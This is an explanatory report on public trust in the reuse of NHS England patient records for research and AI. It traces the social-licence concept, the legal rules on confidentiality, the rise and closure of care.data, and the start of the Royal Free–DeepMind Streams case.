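# Public trust and the use of NHS patient data for AI, from care.data to the Federated Data Platform

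## What a social licence is, and who controls an NHS record

Since 2013 ministers and NHS bodies in England have scrapped, paused or cut short several large schemes for linking or reusing patient records, although they believed the schemes were lawful.

The National Health Service (NHS) treats nearly everyone who lives in England and keeps records on all of them. Clinicians use a patient's record for direct care, which means treating that patient. Any other use is secondary use, such as planning how many beds a hospital needs, comparing two drugs, or training an AI system to predict who will fall ill. Governments have long wanted more secondary use, partly for the money. Vezyridis and Timmons, in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, quote an estimate that analysis of electronic records could save the NHS between £16.5 billion and £66 billion a year, a range so wide that it is more a hope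 than a forecast. The argument continues in December 2026, as Parliament considers a Health Bill that would create a single patient record for everyone in England. PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) argues that the plan depends on trust as well as on usable data.

When a scheme stops despite having a legal basis, a budget and working software, one common explanation among researchers in medical ethics is that it lacked a social licence.

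### Where the idea came from

A social licence is society's informal permission for an activity, which society can refuse or withdraw even where the law allows the activity. The usual example is mining, where a company may hold a valid government permit and still face protests and lawsuits that keep it from digging. Jim Cooney, a Canadian mining executive, described a two-track approval process, with one track for the permit and one for the support of local communities and their allies, according to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*. In 1996 the deputy chairman of the mining company BHP told an Australian newspaper that a company needed "broad community consent". He admitted that BHP had misjudged the communities along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea, whose landholders had taken it to court over damage to the river.

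The phrase "social licence" was in use before March 1997, when many writers say Cooney invented it at a World Bank conference. Cooney gives the same account in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found the phrase in a Shell executive's speech of June 1996 and in an American doctoral thesis on colleges from the month before. Both used it in passing, as if it were already familiar. Vanclay also traced a closely related phrase, "licence to operate", to an inquiry into British business that the Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995. The inquiry's final report criticised old-fashioned firms for believing that "the law adequately describes the public acceptability of business conduct". Vanclay could not find who coined "social licence", but he thinks it may have come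 from corporate management, because the inquiry's programme director recalled hearing of a "licence to operate" in about 1992 from a former managing director at BP. Critics of the idea still object to its business associations.

In medicine, the idea of a social licence has a separate source in the work of Everett Hughes, an American sociologist who studied occupations in the 1950s. Hughes observed that society gives some occupations a licence to do things it forbids to everyone else. A doctor, for example, may ask a stranger about her sexual history or cut into her abdomen. The occupation then claims a mandate, or the right to define proper conduct in its own field.

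Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, brought the two traditions together to explain why care.data, a plan to copy GP records into a national database, met such resistance. They started from earlier research on why people agree to take part in medical studies. Few participants decide on the basis of the consent form's details. They consider whether they trust the people recruiting them, how they expect the research to be run, and whether they think it worthwhile. From this, Carter and colleagues derived conditions for a social licence: there must be reciprocity, beginning with two-way communication; nobody may exploit the people whose data it is; and the work must serve the public good, which can include making money if the users of the data can be held to account. They called these conditions necessary "and hopefully sufficient".

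A social licence can also allow more than the rules do. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences, a body of senior medical researchers, argued that the committee then vetting access to records was stricter than patients would be, and urged the system to be bold. The Academy did not use the phrase "social licence", but Carter and colleagues read its report as making an optimistic claim about it.

Four words tend to run together in these debates, and the difference between them matters for every scheme since care.data.

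Trust is an attitude towards someone, about something, and trust in one part of the system does not carry over to another. In a Health Foundation survey of 7,100 people, cited in Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026), 69% trusted their GP practice with their data and 34% trusted national government. *Data-driven research and healthcare* (2023) starts from the puzzle that the NHS is among the most trusted institutions in Britain, yet people do not extend that trust to its data sharing with private companies.

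Trustworthiness is a quality of the institution. A hospital that logs every opening of a record and disciplines staff who look up their neighbours is trustworthy in that respect, whether or not its patients know about the log. Patients' trust may not match how careful a hospital is, and an advertising campaign might raise that trust without making the hospital more trustworthy.

Legality depends on statute and case law. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave a new national body the power to obtain identifiable records from GP practices, whether or not patients approved.

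A use of power is legitimate when people accept it as rightful, including those who would have decided otherwise. Carter and colleagues write that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy". Vezyridis and Timmons point out that QResearch and the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, two research databases drawn from GP records, attracted none of the opposition that care.data did.

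A social licence is closest to legitimacy, except that people can withdraw it at any time. Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021) stress in *The social licence for data-intensive health research* that it needs continuous upkeep and that a licence in one domain may not count in another. Trust in AI at the bedside also seems to depend on context. In *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, a qualitative study of 34 people, participants cared most about reliable performance when care was short-term, and more about relationships and support when it was long-term. The study is small and concerns the use of AI in care, not the use of records to build it.

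### Who holds the record

English law gives nobody a simple right of ownership over the information in a medical record, and an official review in 2013 confirmed that patients do not own their data. Legal responsibility depends mainly on who controls the data. A data controller decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. A data processor handles data on the controller's instructions. When a GP practice buys record software, the practice is the controller and the software company is a processor. Palantir, the American company whose software runs the Federated Data Platform (FDP), is also a processor, but on a larger scale, because the platform connects data held by hospitals and other NHS bodies.

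The GP practice holds most of a patient's history. It is usually a small partnership of doctors working under contract to the NHS. The practice is the controller of that record, and each hospital trust controls its own. Ministers have therefore never had a single NHS record to hand over, and a national scheme has to extract data from thousands of separate controllers. The GPs among them see themselves as guardians. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, called GPs the "long-time and dedicated custodians of patient data" in the BMA's *GPs have ‘real concerns’ over Single Patient Record* (2026).

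The third holder is the national body that collects data from the others. It began in 2013 as the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), and the government renamed it NHS Digital in 2016 and merged it into NHS England, the body that runs the health service, in 2023. Until the merger, the organisation that collected records was somewhat separate from the one that planned services with them. According to the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*, the Bill would abolish NHS England, pass its powers to the Department of Health and Social Care, and let the Secretary of State compel GPs to disclose data for the single patient record. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, has reported that GPs would not be controllers of the data in that record, and that NHS England expected to be. If NHS England is abolished, control would presumably pass to the department. Only a third of people trust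 national government with their data.

Control of patient records can also give GPs conflicting duties. Vezyridis and Timmons describe how care.data gave practices a statutory duty to send records to HSCIC, while data protection law still required them to treat patients fairly, which included explaining a programme that the GPs knew little about. HSCIC at first regarded itself as the sole controller of the extracted data, but later accepted joint control with the practices.

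### The rules on disclosure

Two bodies of law apply to a patient's record, and a scheme must satisfy both of them.

Data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018, covers all personal data. A controller needs a lawful basis for using the data, such as carrying out a public task. Because health data are sensitive, it must also meet a further condition, such as providing health care or doing research with safeguards. Consent is one possible basis, but NHS bodies seldom rely on it. The controller must also tell people what it does with their data and assess the risks of a high-risk project before starting.

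The duty of confidentiality is older and comes from court judgments. It limits what a clinician may disclose of what a patient has told them. A clinician may disclose this information when the patient consents, when a statute requires or permits it, or when a strong public interest outweighs the duty, for example to prevent a serious crime. Consent can be implied for direct care. A patient who agrees to see a heart specialist expects the GP to write to the specialist, and the GP does not ask for a signature. Patients rarely object to this kind of sharing, since they want the people treating them to know what is wrong.

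Implied consent depends on what the patient would expect, so it does not cover uses that would surprise them. A patient who sees a GP about a cough has not implicitly agreed that a company may use the notes to train software. A scheme can therefore have a sound basis in data protection law and still breach confidentiality, and several of the disputes since 2013 have centred on this difference.

Secondary use of identifiable records therefore needs explicit consent or another legal route. One such route is section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, with the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002, often called COPI. Together they allow the duty of confidentiality to be set aside for medical purposes if asking for consent is impractical and anonymous data would not be enough. The Health Research Authority decides research applications, and the Secretary of State decides the rest.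 Approval permits a controller to disclose records but does not require it to, and data protection law still applies. The national data opt-out, which lets patients refuse the use of their records for research and planning, also applies in most cases.

The 2012 Act allows the national body to require practices to supply data, and a practice that complies does not breach confidence. HSCIC could therefore plan to collect identifiable GP records without asking patients, and its lawyers could be fairly comfortable with the plan.

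Anonymous data fall outside both sets of rules, which makes anonymity attractive to anyone designing a scheme, but few useful datasets are anonymous. De-identified records, with names and addresses removed or replaced by codes, can still identify a person through a rare disease or an unusual sequence of dates. HSCIC acknowledged a small risk of this kind, but Carter and colleagues note that the leaflet sent to households about care.data did not mention it.

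### Who can stop a disclosure

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection and is the only one of the official watchdogs that can impose real penalties. It can demand information, issue reprimands, order an organisation to stop using data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It cannot license a scheme in advance or waive the duty of confidentiality. It can take confidentiality into account, because data protection law requires processing to be lawful in general, and a breach of confidence is unlawful.

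The National Data Guardian advises and challenges the health system on the use of confidential patient information. The government created the post in November 2014, and a 2018 Act gave it a statutory basis. Section 1 of the Act lets the holder publish guidance to which public bodies and NHS providers "must have regard", meaning they must consider it and should have a reason for departing from it. This duty does not cover her less formal advice. The National Data Guardian (2024) describes her post as "non-regulatory, advice-giving", and according to her website, she cannot investigate individual complaints.

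Her influence rests on publicity and access. When campaigners raised concerns about contractors' access to identifiable data around the FDP, the National Data Guardian (2026) asked NHS England for information, received it, and revised her public statement. She had less success with the Health Bill. She told the parliamentary committee to remove a power that would lift the duty of confidence from the single patient record, arguing that implied consent and an existing statutory duty already covered sharing for individual care. According to written evidence from Eden Openly, a health-education platform that supports her position, the committee approved the clause without deciding on the amendment.

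The Confidentiality Advisory Group examines applications under section 251. It considers whether the purpose is medical and in the public interest, and whether the applicant could instead get consent or use less data. It then advises the Health Research Authority or the Secretary of State, who decides. It does not review schemes that use another legal route. This is a large exception, because the national body can collect data under its own powers.

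Nobody in this arrangement is responsible for granting a social licence or noticing when one has been lost. The National Data Guardian comes closest to having this role. In her *Annual report 2024-25* (2025), the Guardian, Nicola Byrne, argued for a principle of "no surprises" and warned that without trust digital projects risk "costly setbacks, abandonment and missed opportunities".

### Objections, and a test

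The most common complaint about social licence is that it is vague. Muller and colleagues searched the biomedical literature and found only nine publications that described the concept in any useful way. The descriptions differ on who grants the licence (the public, local communities, "stakeholders") and are unclear about what it permits. In one, it is a privilege "to do things" that others may not. Muller and colleagues concede that the requirements "remain vague". Defenders can answer that the conditions set by Carter and colleagues are definite enough to design with, because one can check whether a scheme returns something to patients and bars exploitative users. A licence doesn't need unanimity either. Carter and colleagues ask for a result, and a process, that reasonable citizens could recognise as defensible. This reply is fair, but it leaves unclear how much opposition amounts to refusal,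 which a minister facing a million opt-outs would want to know.

A more damaging criticism is that people can tell a licence was missing only after a scheme fails, so the failure is both the evidence for the missing licence and the thing it is supposed to explain. Vanclay, who defends the concept, makes the difficulty worse by insisting that it is a metaphor and "certainly not something that should be measured". He argues that protest shows a licence is missing, but that the absence of protest does not show that anyone has granted one. By that standard, the lack of protest over QResearch is weak evidence of a licence, because many patients may never have heard of it. Surveys are also weak predictors of how the public will react to a particular scheme. The Academy of Medical Sciences was confident of public support in 2006, eight years before the outcry over care.data. When Understanding Patient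 Data, which studies public attitudes to health data, polled 1,279 people in 2026, 89% said they were comfortable with the use of their data, but 49% of the whole sample said it depended on the situation.

A social licence can also become a public relations exercise. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, described the idea as an industry's response to opposition and found that it offered no way to restore the confidence of affected communities. According to the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Glossary of terms*, some scholars avoid the phrase because it encourages companies to think only about threats to their own business. The suspicion is nearly as old as the term. In 1996 a British investment columnist noted that a utility company keen on its licence to operate also had an unusually long list of PR advisers. Carter and colleagues accept the danger and distinguish dialogue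 that can change a decision from campaigns that try to "capture" the public for a decision already taken. The distinction is a good one, and it is easy to check by looking for something in the scheme that changed because the public objected.

Opponents can misuse the term too. Cooney complained that critics of mining now treat a social licence as an inviolable principle, and anyone who dislikes a project can claim that it lacks one. Unlike Parliament, campaign groups are not elected. The best reply is that, even after a vote in Parliament, patients who distrust a record can keep things from their doctor, and GPs who distrust a scheme can be slow to cooperate. This is a practical point and does not settle whether they are right to do so.

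A counterfactual test avoids much of this difficulty. If a scheme that stopped would have gone ahead had the public and doctors accepted it, with the same law, money, software and ministers, then acceptance was the binding constraint. A binding constraint here is the condition that stops or reshapes a project that law, money and technology would have allowed. Economists similarly call a limit on a factory's output binding if removing it would raise production. The test includes doctors as well as patients because GPs are controllers, so their refusal can stop the flow of data even when the public is indifferent.

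The answer is always a judgement, since nobody can rerun the events. The most useful evidence is a comparison with a similar scheme on the same legal footing that met less opposition, or with the same scheme revived after its sponsors had repaired relations with the public and changed nothing else. The test can mislead in two situations. In the first, a project faces two obstacles, either of which would have been enough to stop it. Removing public opposition would then change nothing, and the test would count trust as one obstacle among several, even if it was a serious one. In the second, protest brings a legal defect to light. Without the protest, the scheme might well have gone ahead unlawfully, so the test would point to public acceptance when the underlying fault lay in the law. The defect and the protest that exposed it then need separate accounts.

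## care.data, 2013 to 2016

NHS England announced care.data early in 2013. The scheme already had the backing of an Act of Parliament, a national body to run it and software that could copy records out of GP surgeries. NHS England planned to start in September 2013, then postponed the start to spring 2014. It closed the programme in July 2016 without having collected any GP records.

### What would have left the surgery

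care.data was meant to fill a gap in the NHS's national patient data. Since the 1980s the NHS has logged every hospital admission in England in a database called Hospital Episode Statistics, which by 2013 also covered outpatient appointments and emergency visits. The database held no prescriptions or test results, so a patient whose GP managed her diabetes well might hardly appear in it.

Each month, the General Practice Extraction Service would copy coded entries from every practice for HSCIC, the national data body. These would cover diagnoses, referrals, prescriptions, vaccinations and measurements such as blood pressure, but not free text typed by doctors. The service would also copy each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, which HSCIC would use to link the entries to the patient's hospital records. HSCIC would then replace these identifiers with a code before most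 releases of the data. *Care.data and access to UK health records*, by Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, also lists entries that HSCIC would not collect because they were too sensitive, including HIV status, abortions, fertility treatment and abuse. The National AIDS Trust worried that people with HIV might lose out if the NHS had no data on them.

Universities, hospital trusts, think tanks, drug companies and other private firms could all apply for the data, which HSCIC sorted into three colour-coded categories. Green data were averages for large groups, which HSCIC could publish. Amber data followed single patients through the health service under a code, and approved analysts could buy them for approved purposes. Red data included details such as NHS numbers and postcodes, and HSCIC expected to release them only in exceptional cases such as a public health emergency. Privacy experts worried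 especially about the amber data, because a company that held other information on the same people, such as insurance claims, might be able to identify them. An HSCIC committee would vet applications, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group would also review requests for sensitive, identifiable data. Presser and colleagues found it unclear how the committee would decide what counted as research.

NHS England gave the scheme six aims, five of which concerned patients and the quality of services. The sixth, which Carter and colleagues single out, was to drive economic growth by making England the default place in the world for research on health services. The scheme's main sponsor was Tim Kelsey, NHS England's national director for patients and information. He had earlier founded Dr Foster, a company that analysed hospital performance and sold its findings to health bodies, including the NHS.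 The sixth aim and Kelsey's background gave people reason to suspect a commercial motive.

### A duty in statute and an opt-out by promise

GPs were legally required to supply the data. Section 259 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 let HSCIC require records from practices. HSCIC later used the same section in its *Data Provision Notice Patient Objections Management* (2015) to order every practice to send in the codes that recorded patients' objections.

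Patients had no legal choice. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection* (Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues, 2015) quotes the ICO's January 2014 advice that, because a statute required the disclosure, the main parts of the Data Protection Act did not apply, and neither GPs nor patients could use the Act to stop it. The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had offered patients an opt-out, but the ICO said of it that "we can't regulate it".

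Hunt had made the offer in two speeches. Dame Fiona Caldicott, then National Data Guardian, gives the dates in her *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016). On 26 April 2013 he said that the NHS would respect patients' objections to personal data in their GP records going to HSCIC. On 12 September he added that patients only had to speak to their GP and their information "won't leave the GP surgery". This became the type 1 opt-out. HSCIC's guide to confidentiality, also published on 12 September, offered a second choice, the type 2 opt-out, which let patients stop HSCIC from passing on identifiable information from any source, including hospitals.

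It was hard to establish what an objection would do in practice. In its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2014), NHS England accepted that patients must know how the NHS uses identifiable data about them. Sterckx and colleagues found in the same document that HSCIC would still receive type 1 objectors' clinical data, without identifiers. By contrast, Davies (2014) said in a letter from HSCIC that only a count of the objections would leave the practice. According to both sources, HSCIC would collect and link type 2 objectors' records, then remove the identifiers before releasing them. Sterckx and colleagues think an opt-out can be ethical for a scheme like this, but they call this version "conscription" because patients who have opted out would reasonably expect that nobody is using their data at all.

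### The leaflet and the pause

In August 2013 NHS England wrote to GPs and gave them eight weeks to tell their patients about the scheme, but offered no money or staff to help. GPs were still responsible under data protection law for handling patients' data fairly, and some of their local committees discussed a boycott. In October NHS England agreed to pay for a £2 million publicity campaign.

The main part of the campaign was a leaflet, *Better information means better care*, which Royal Mail began delivering in January 2014 and which was meant to reach 26.5 million homes. It was not addressed to anyone by name, had no opt-out form, and mentioned care.data only in directing readers to a website. Caldicott's oversight panel advised NHS England that the leaflet was not fit for purpose, but the text had already gone to the printers. medConfidential, a group that campaigners founded in 2013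 to oppose the scheme, says in *What actually happened with care.data* that homes that had opted out of junk mail did not get the leaflet, and that other copies arrived folded inside pizza menus. In a BBC-commissioned poll of 860 people in February, 29% remembered receiving it.

The doctors' opposition was better organised than the public's. In a survey of 400 GPs that January, 41% said they would opt their own records out of the scheme and 16% were undecided. An Oxford GP threatened to opt out every patient on his list. On 18 February 2014, after criticism from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the BMA and the patients' body Healthwatch England, NHS England postponed the first extraction, initially for six months. Kelsey conceded that the programme was close to "a crisis in public trust".

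### Where hospital records had already gone

In the same month it emerged that HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had supplied hospital data to an actuarial body. Newspapers reported that the NHS had sold patients' records to insurers. HSCIC replied that it charged only to cover its costs. In March the press found that the management consultants PA Consulting had obtained the entire Hospital Episode Statistics dataset. In April HSCIC published a register for 2013 listing 160 recipients, 56 of them in the private sector.

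The Care Act 2014, passed in May, allowed HSCIC to release data only for health care, adult social care or the promotion of health. Sterckx and colleagues thought this would keep the data from actuaries who set the terms of life insurance, but noted that drug companies could still obtain it and that the boundary of permitted uses was unclear.

HSCIC's board asked Sir Nick Partridge, one of its non-executive directors, to find out what data the Information Centre had released between 2005 and 2013. In *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre*, Partridge (2014) reported 3,059 releases from which someone might have been able to identify a patient. Most went to public or academic bodies, including 879 to universities and 827 to the Department of Health and the wider NHS, while 588 went to private companies. The records were mainly codes and numbers without names, and Partridge thought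 many people wrongly believed that insurers could easily read their medical notes.

Partridge found that no single office handled requests for data, and that the Information Centre did not properly check that recipients deleted data when their agreements ended. Until 2009 the Centre had outsourced the release of hospital statistics to Northgate, and Partridge's team could not confirm that the right committee had approved any of the releases it sampled from those years. Nine long-running university studies, on subjects such as diet and cancer, were receiving death records without the legal permission they needed, and HSCIC suspended them. For two releases, nobody could say who had received the data. Partridge concluded that it was "not clear if data has been released for appropriate purposes in all cases".

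Partridge also counted requests from the police and immigration authorities to trace people through NHS registration records, a service few patients can have known about. Of the 28,744 requests made between 2008 and 2013, 10,647 succeeded, most of them from the UK Border Agency. The searches disclosed the health area where a person had last registered with a GP, but no clinical information.

The accountancy firm PwC did the detailed work in six weeks and reached a milder conclusion. Its *Data Release Review* (2014) describes the faults in a sample of about 10% of releases as procedural, without "significant or systemic failings". PwC worked from the Information Centre's own records. It did not ask recipients what they had received, or check whether they had kept to the stated purpose or destroyed the data afterwards, so its review could not have settled the public's main worry.

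Partridge made nine recommendations. He said HSCIC should use one process for all releases and one standard agreement with penalties for breaking it, audit recipients, and keep a public register. He also said it should develop a way for outsiders to analyse data without taking copies.

MPs on the Commons Health Committee questioned him on 1 July 2014, together with Kelsey and HSCIC's chair, Kingsley Manning. The transcript, *Handling NHS patient data* (House of Commons Health Committee, 2014), shows that one of the two missing releases was a record Northgate had created by mistake, when no data had been released. The other was for a cancer study in which someone had misspelt a researcher's name.

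Three reinsurance and actuarial companies held hospital data under agreements that ran to 2015 or 2016. Partridge had made sure that HSCIC asked them to delete it. One agreed, but SCOR and Milliman said they would carry on. Manning, HSCIC's chair, told the committee that HSCIC had no power to insist. Ministers had told the public that the new Act would end purely commercial use. Manning said nobody could lawfully use the data to set an individual's premium, but he believed the Act still allowed insurers to study chronic illness and life expectancy across their customers, subject to the Confidentiality Advisory Group's advice.

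Manning also promised that HSCIC would require new applications for all 777 of its current data agreements, and would make organisations whose agreements had ended certify that they had deleted the data. Outsiders would see care.data records only inside a "data lab" that HSCIC controlled. One MP asked why nobody had thought of that before, and Manning replied that it had been too difficult technically. Barbara Keeley, a Labour MP, objected to Partridge's statement that nobody had ever complained of a breach of confidence. She cited Helen Wilkinson, an NHS practice manager who left the NHS altogether after a hospital wrongly recorded her as an alcoholic and the record reached a private company. According to The BMJ (2014), MPs called the review "devastating", and Partridge apologised when they asked why he had not done so.

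In November, Partridge reported in HSCIC's *Update on my recommendations for action* (2014) that the ICO had found no sign that anyone had re-identified patients in the cases it investigated. The harm investigators could document was a loss of control over the data and of confidence in the people holding it.

### Opt-outs that nobody applied

In October 2014 NHS England tried to restart the scheme on a smaller scale, naming four "pathfinder" areas (Leeds, Somerset, West Hampshire, and Blackburn with Darwen) with 265 practices and about 2 million patients in total. It planned to test addressed letters, emails and texts there before extracting any data. Presser and colleagues complained that NHS England had not explained why it chose these areas or how it would judge success. Blackburn with Darwen was due to begin in June 2015, but no practice had sent any data by the time the programme closed.

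The type 2 opt-out had not worked. Patients had been registering it with their GPs since early 2014, but HSCIC had gone on releasing their identifiable data. In January 2015 HSCIC admitted to Parliament that there was a fault in the code. According to Presser and colleagues, the objection as recorded covered information used for patients' direct care. NHS England confirmed in *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) that the opt-out was "not currently live".

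Although the ICO could not regulate a ministerial promise, it could act against an organisation that did not do what it had told people it would. Digital Health's *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015) reports the ICO's finding that HSCIC had broken the first principle of the Data Protection Act, which requires fair and lawful use of personal data, by leaving about 700,000 objections unapplied for so long. In April 2016 HSCIC signed an undertaking, a formal promise to put things right. It had to honour the objections by 19 October and, as Think Digital Partners (2017) reported, make the affected patients aware of what had happened.

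In July 2016, medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner that the changes fell far short of what the public had been led to expect (*Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC*, 2016). The dispute was about what counted as "identifiable" data. HSCIC (2016) had explained that, for the regional offices that supplied data to NHS planners, it could either remove objectors' records or release data anonymised to the ICO's code of practice, which the opt-out did not cover. A patient who had asked HSCIC not to share her hospital record might therefore still be in the file, under a code. The ICO's auditors visited in December 2016 and found a small amount of work left to do. In February 2017 the ICO decided that it need take no regulatory action (Digital Health, *NHS Digital will not face "regulatory action" from ICO*, 2017), so HSCIC was not fined, although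 it had broken data protection law for about two years.

### How many people opted out

Press reports and later accounts give opt-out totals of 700,000, 1.2 million, 1.5 million and 1.9 million. The figures differ because they cover different types of opt-out at different dates.

The figure of 700,000 was an estimate of type 2 objections made before HSCIC had collected the codes. In April 2016, once HSCIC had them, its *Care Information Choices, England* (2016) reported the first official figure, 2.2% of more than 56 million patients, or about 1.2 million people.

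The 1.5 million figure counts type 1 objections. HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016) gives 1,461,877, which the HSJ's *HSCIC publishes fresh data on people opting out of Care.data* (2016) rounded up. This is a count of codes in GP records. The number of people is probably lower, because someone who objected at one practice and then moved to another could appear twice, and HSCIC could not remove the duplicates. Adding the two types together would also overcount people, because many patients registered both.

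No official count made during care.data comes near 1.9 million. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, England* (2018) has the closest official count, 1,846,250 type 1 codes in March 2018. If the 1.9 million figure comes from that count, it describes the position almost two years after care.data ended. The best official figures for care.data are about 1.2 million type 2 objectors and at most 1.46 million type 1 objectors in spring 2016. The national data opt-out replaced type 2 in May 2018.

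About one in 45 patients nationally had registered a type 2 objection, but many of the others had never heard of the scheme, and those who had heard of it needed to go to their GP to object, without a form. Phil Booth of medConfidential said that some practices had rates of up to 15%. Caldicott describes a much lower rate in Leeds, a pathfinder area where hospitals and GPs had shared records for direct care for more than 18 months. The organisers had agreed with local patients and staff what the shared record would contain, and 67 people out of 760,000 opted out, or about one in 11,000. The gap cannot show how much the local consultation achieved, because the two schemes also differed in purpose and in the amount of bad press they received.

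### Caldicott's review and the closure

Hunt asked Caldicott in September 2015 for new security standards and a simpler opt-out. Her team took evidence from doctors, researchers and campaigners, ran eight focus groups and surveyed more than 400 patients online. She found that the public broadly trusted the NHS to look after records, though data breaches had reduced that trust. People accepted sharing for their own care but had mixed views about other uses. They disliked the idea of insurers and marketing firms having their information, and few knew that private companies already did a good deal of NHS work. Neither patients nor staff understood the existing opt-outs.

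Half of Fiona Caldicott's twenty recommendations dealt with consent and public explanation, and most of the rest with security. She proposed ten security standards for every organisation that handles health records, tougher penalties for deliberate breaches, and criminal penalties for re-identifying people in anonymised data. She also proposed a single new opt-out covering all uses beyond direct care, with exceptions for legal requirements and overriding public interest. She wanted the government to test whether people preferred the opt-out as one question or two, and to hold a full public consultation before changing anything.

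The proposed opt-out would not apply to data anonymised to the ICO's code. Caldicott also wanted records to flow into HSCIC eventually, even from people who had objected, so that it could build complete datasets and strip out the identifiers. She reasoned that NHS planners would stop asking for identifiable records if they had good de-identified ones. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) did not accept the exemption for data flows required by the 2012 Act, the route by which care.data would have collected its records. In *Type 1 objections and the national data opt-out*, it warned that more confidential information would leave practices without patients' consent.

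Hunt had not asked Caldicott to review care.data, but she observed that her model went further than the one planned for the pathfinders and should replace it. She also told the government to consider the programme's future. NHS England closed care.data on 6 July 2016, the day her report came out. Ministers cited her recommendations as the reason in the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, and passed the job of sharing GP data to another board, which would work with GPs "to retain public confidence". Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016) noted that ministers offered no specific alternative.

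### Bad publicity or a bad bargain

In January 2015, while care.data was still on hold, Carter and colleagues argued that the scheme was lawful but lacked a social licence, for three reasons.

The first was weak warrants of trust, the signs that let people rely on a system without examining it. In a medical study, the consent form and the doctor who hands it over serve as these signs. care.data offered an anonymous leaflet that described the benefits but not the risks, and a busy GP who had been told very little.

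They also thought care.data would rupture the GP's role. Patients confide in a GP on the understanding that the information will stay in the surgery or go only to people treating them. Under care.data, the law would compel GPs to send out those details every month. As an example of the likely damage, Keeley told the Health Committee about a man who had written to her that he had just held something back from his doctor for fear of where the record might go.

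Their third reason was doubt that the scheme was a public good. People who give data to research expect it to help other patients. NHS England described benefits to the nation, including economic growth, but did not make clear which companies could use the records or on what terms.

Carter and colleagues did not interview people about care.data, but Sterckx and colleagues provide some evidence of what people objected to. They read 201 comments on NHS England's care.data web page and others on the *Guardian*'s site, and sorted the complaints into seven kinds. People objected to the secrecy, the threat to privacy, the opt-out, the loss of trust in GPs, the taking of what they saw as their property, commercial use, and uses they found immoral. People who comment are usually angry, so the study shows the range of objections but not how common each one was.

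A competing explanation is that the scheme was sound but NHS England explained it badly. There are good reasons to believe this. Most people did not remember the leaflet, and many wrongly believed that insurers could browse their notes. Caldicott's focus groups generally supported using data to run the NHS when someone explained the benefits clearly, and she concluded that the case for sharing "still needs to be made to the public". NHS England evidently agreed, since it set up the pathfinders largely to test new ways of telling people about the scheme.

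Poor publicity does not seem to have been the main problem, though, because some people objected more once they learned more. A Lancashire GP told Pulse that most of his patients were willing at first because they supposed that emergency doctors would be able to see their records. They wanted to withdraw when he explained that people outside medicine could see the records and that drug companies might use them for research. This is one doctor's experience, but the BMA's position also suggests that the problem went beyond publicity. In July 2014, after a year of argument, its representatives voted that the scheme should not continue in its present form. They objected to the risk of identification, the lack of clarity about who would use the data, the opt-out and the sale of data for profit, none of which a better leaflet would have changed. Understanding Patient Data likewise says that poor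 communication took much of the blame, but that concerns about the scheme itself were a key reason for the pause.

The leaflet was also vague partly because NHS England had not settled the policies it needed to describe. In January 2014 it had no firm rule on insurers and no data lab, and the type 2 opt-out did not work. NHS England would have had to disclose this in an honest leaflet. The changes made over the next two years, such as the Care Act, the register and the audits, were to the scheme and the people running it. No pathfinder ever tested whether people would have accepted care.data if it had been explained well, so the explanation that blames poor communication has not been disproved, but it leaves out most of what the critics asked for.

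On the counterfactual test, lack of acceptance was what held care.data back in February 2014. The law, the money and the software were in place, and extraction was weeks away. However, GPs and NHS England had a legal duty to inform patients, and a leaflet that most people never noticed may not have met it. The disclosures about past releases and the unapplied opt-outs mostly came later, and they help to explain why a six-month pause lasted until the programme closed.

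GPs' acceptance probably mattered more than anyone else's. The 2014 scandal was about hospital records, but HSCIC continued to receive those records and share them with outside organisations, while the GP scheme stopped. HSCIC already held the hospital data. To get the GP records, it needed several thousand practices to cooperate, and many of their doctors had told it that they would not.

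## The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind, 2015 to 2024

A hospital trust controls its own patients' records, so DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, could get them without the cooperation of thousands of GPs. In September 2015, while NHS England was still trying to restart care.data, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to send DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million people. In return, DeepMind would build an app, later called Streams, for the trust's doctors. The trust's three main hospitals were the Royal Free in Hampstead, Barnet Hospital, and Chase Farm in Enfield.

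### An alert for failing kidneys

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often affects people already ill with something else. Doctors detect it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A single reading can mislead because people's usual levels differ, so doctors need an older result for comparison.

The fullest account of the app is Williams (2023), the High Court judgment in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, which draws on evidence from Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped to develop it. Streams ran on dedicated iPhones used by certain Royal Free clinicians. It did not use AI, although it was the subject of one of the best-known disputes about AI and NHS data. It applied a fixed set of NHS rules, with no machine learning, to each patient's creatinine results over time and sent an alert if the change suggested kidney injury.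 The clinician could then open the patient's history in the same app, instead of collecting it from several hospital systems.

The need for a baseline is also why DeepMind held so many records. The hospital could not know which former patients would come back with failing kidneys, so DeepMind stored earlier results for all of them. Julian Huppert, who chaired a panel of outside reviewers for DeepMind, gave this reason in an email attached to *Request for information*, a letter from Caldicott (2016) to the hospital.

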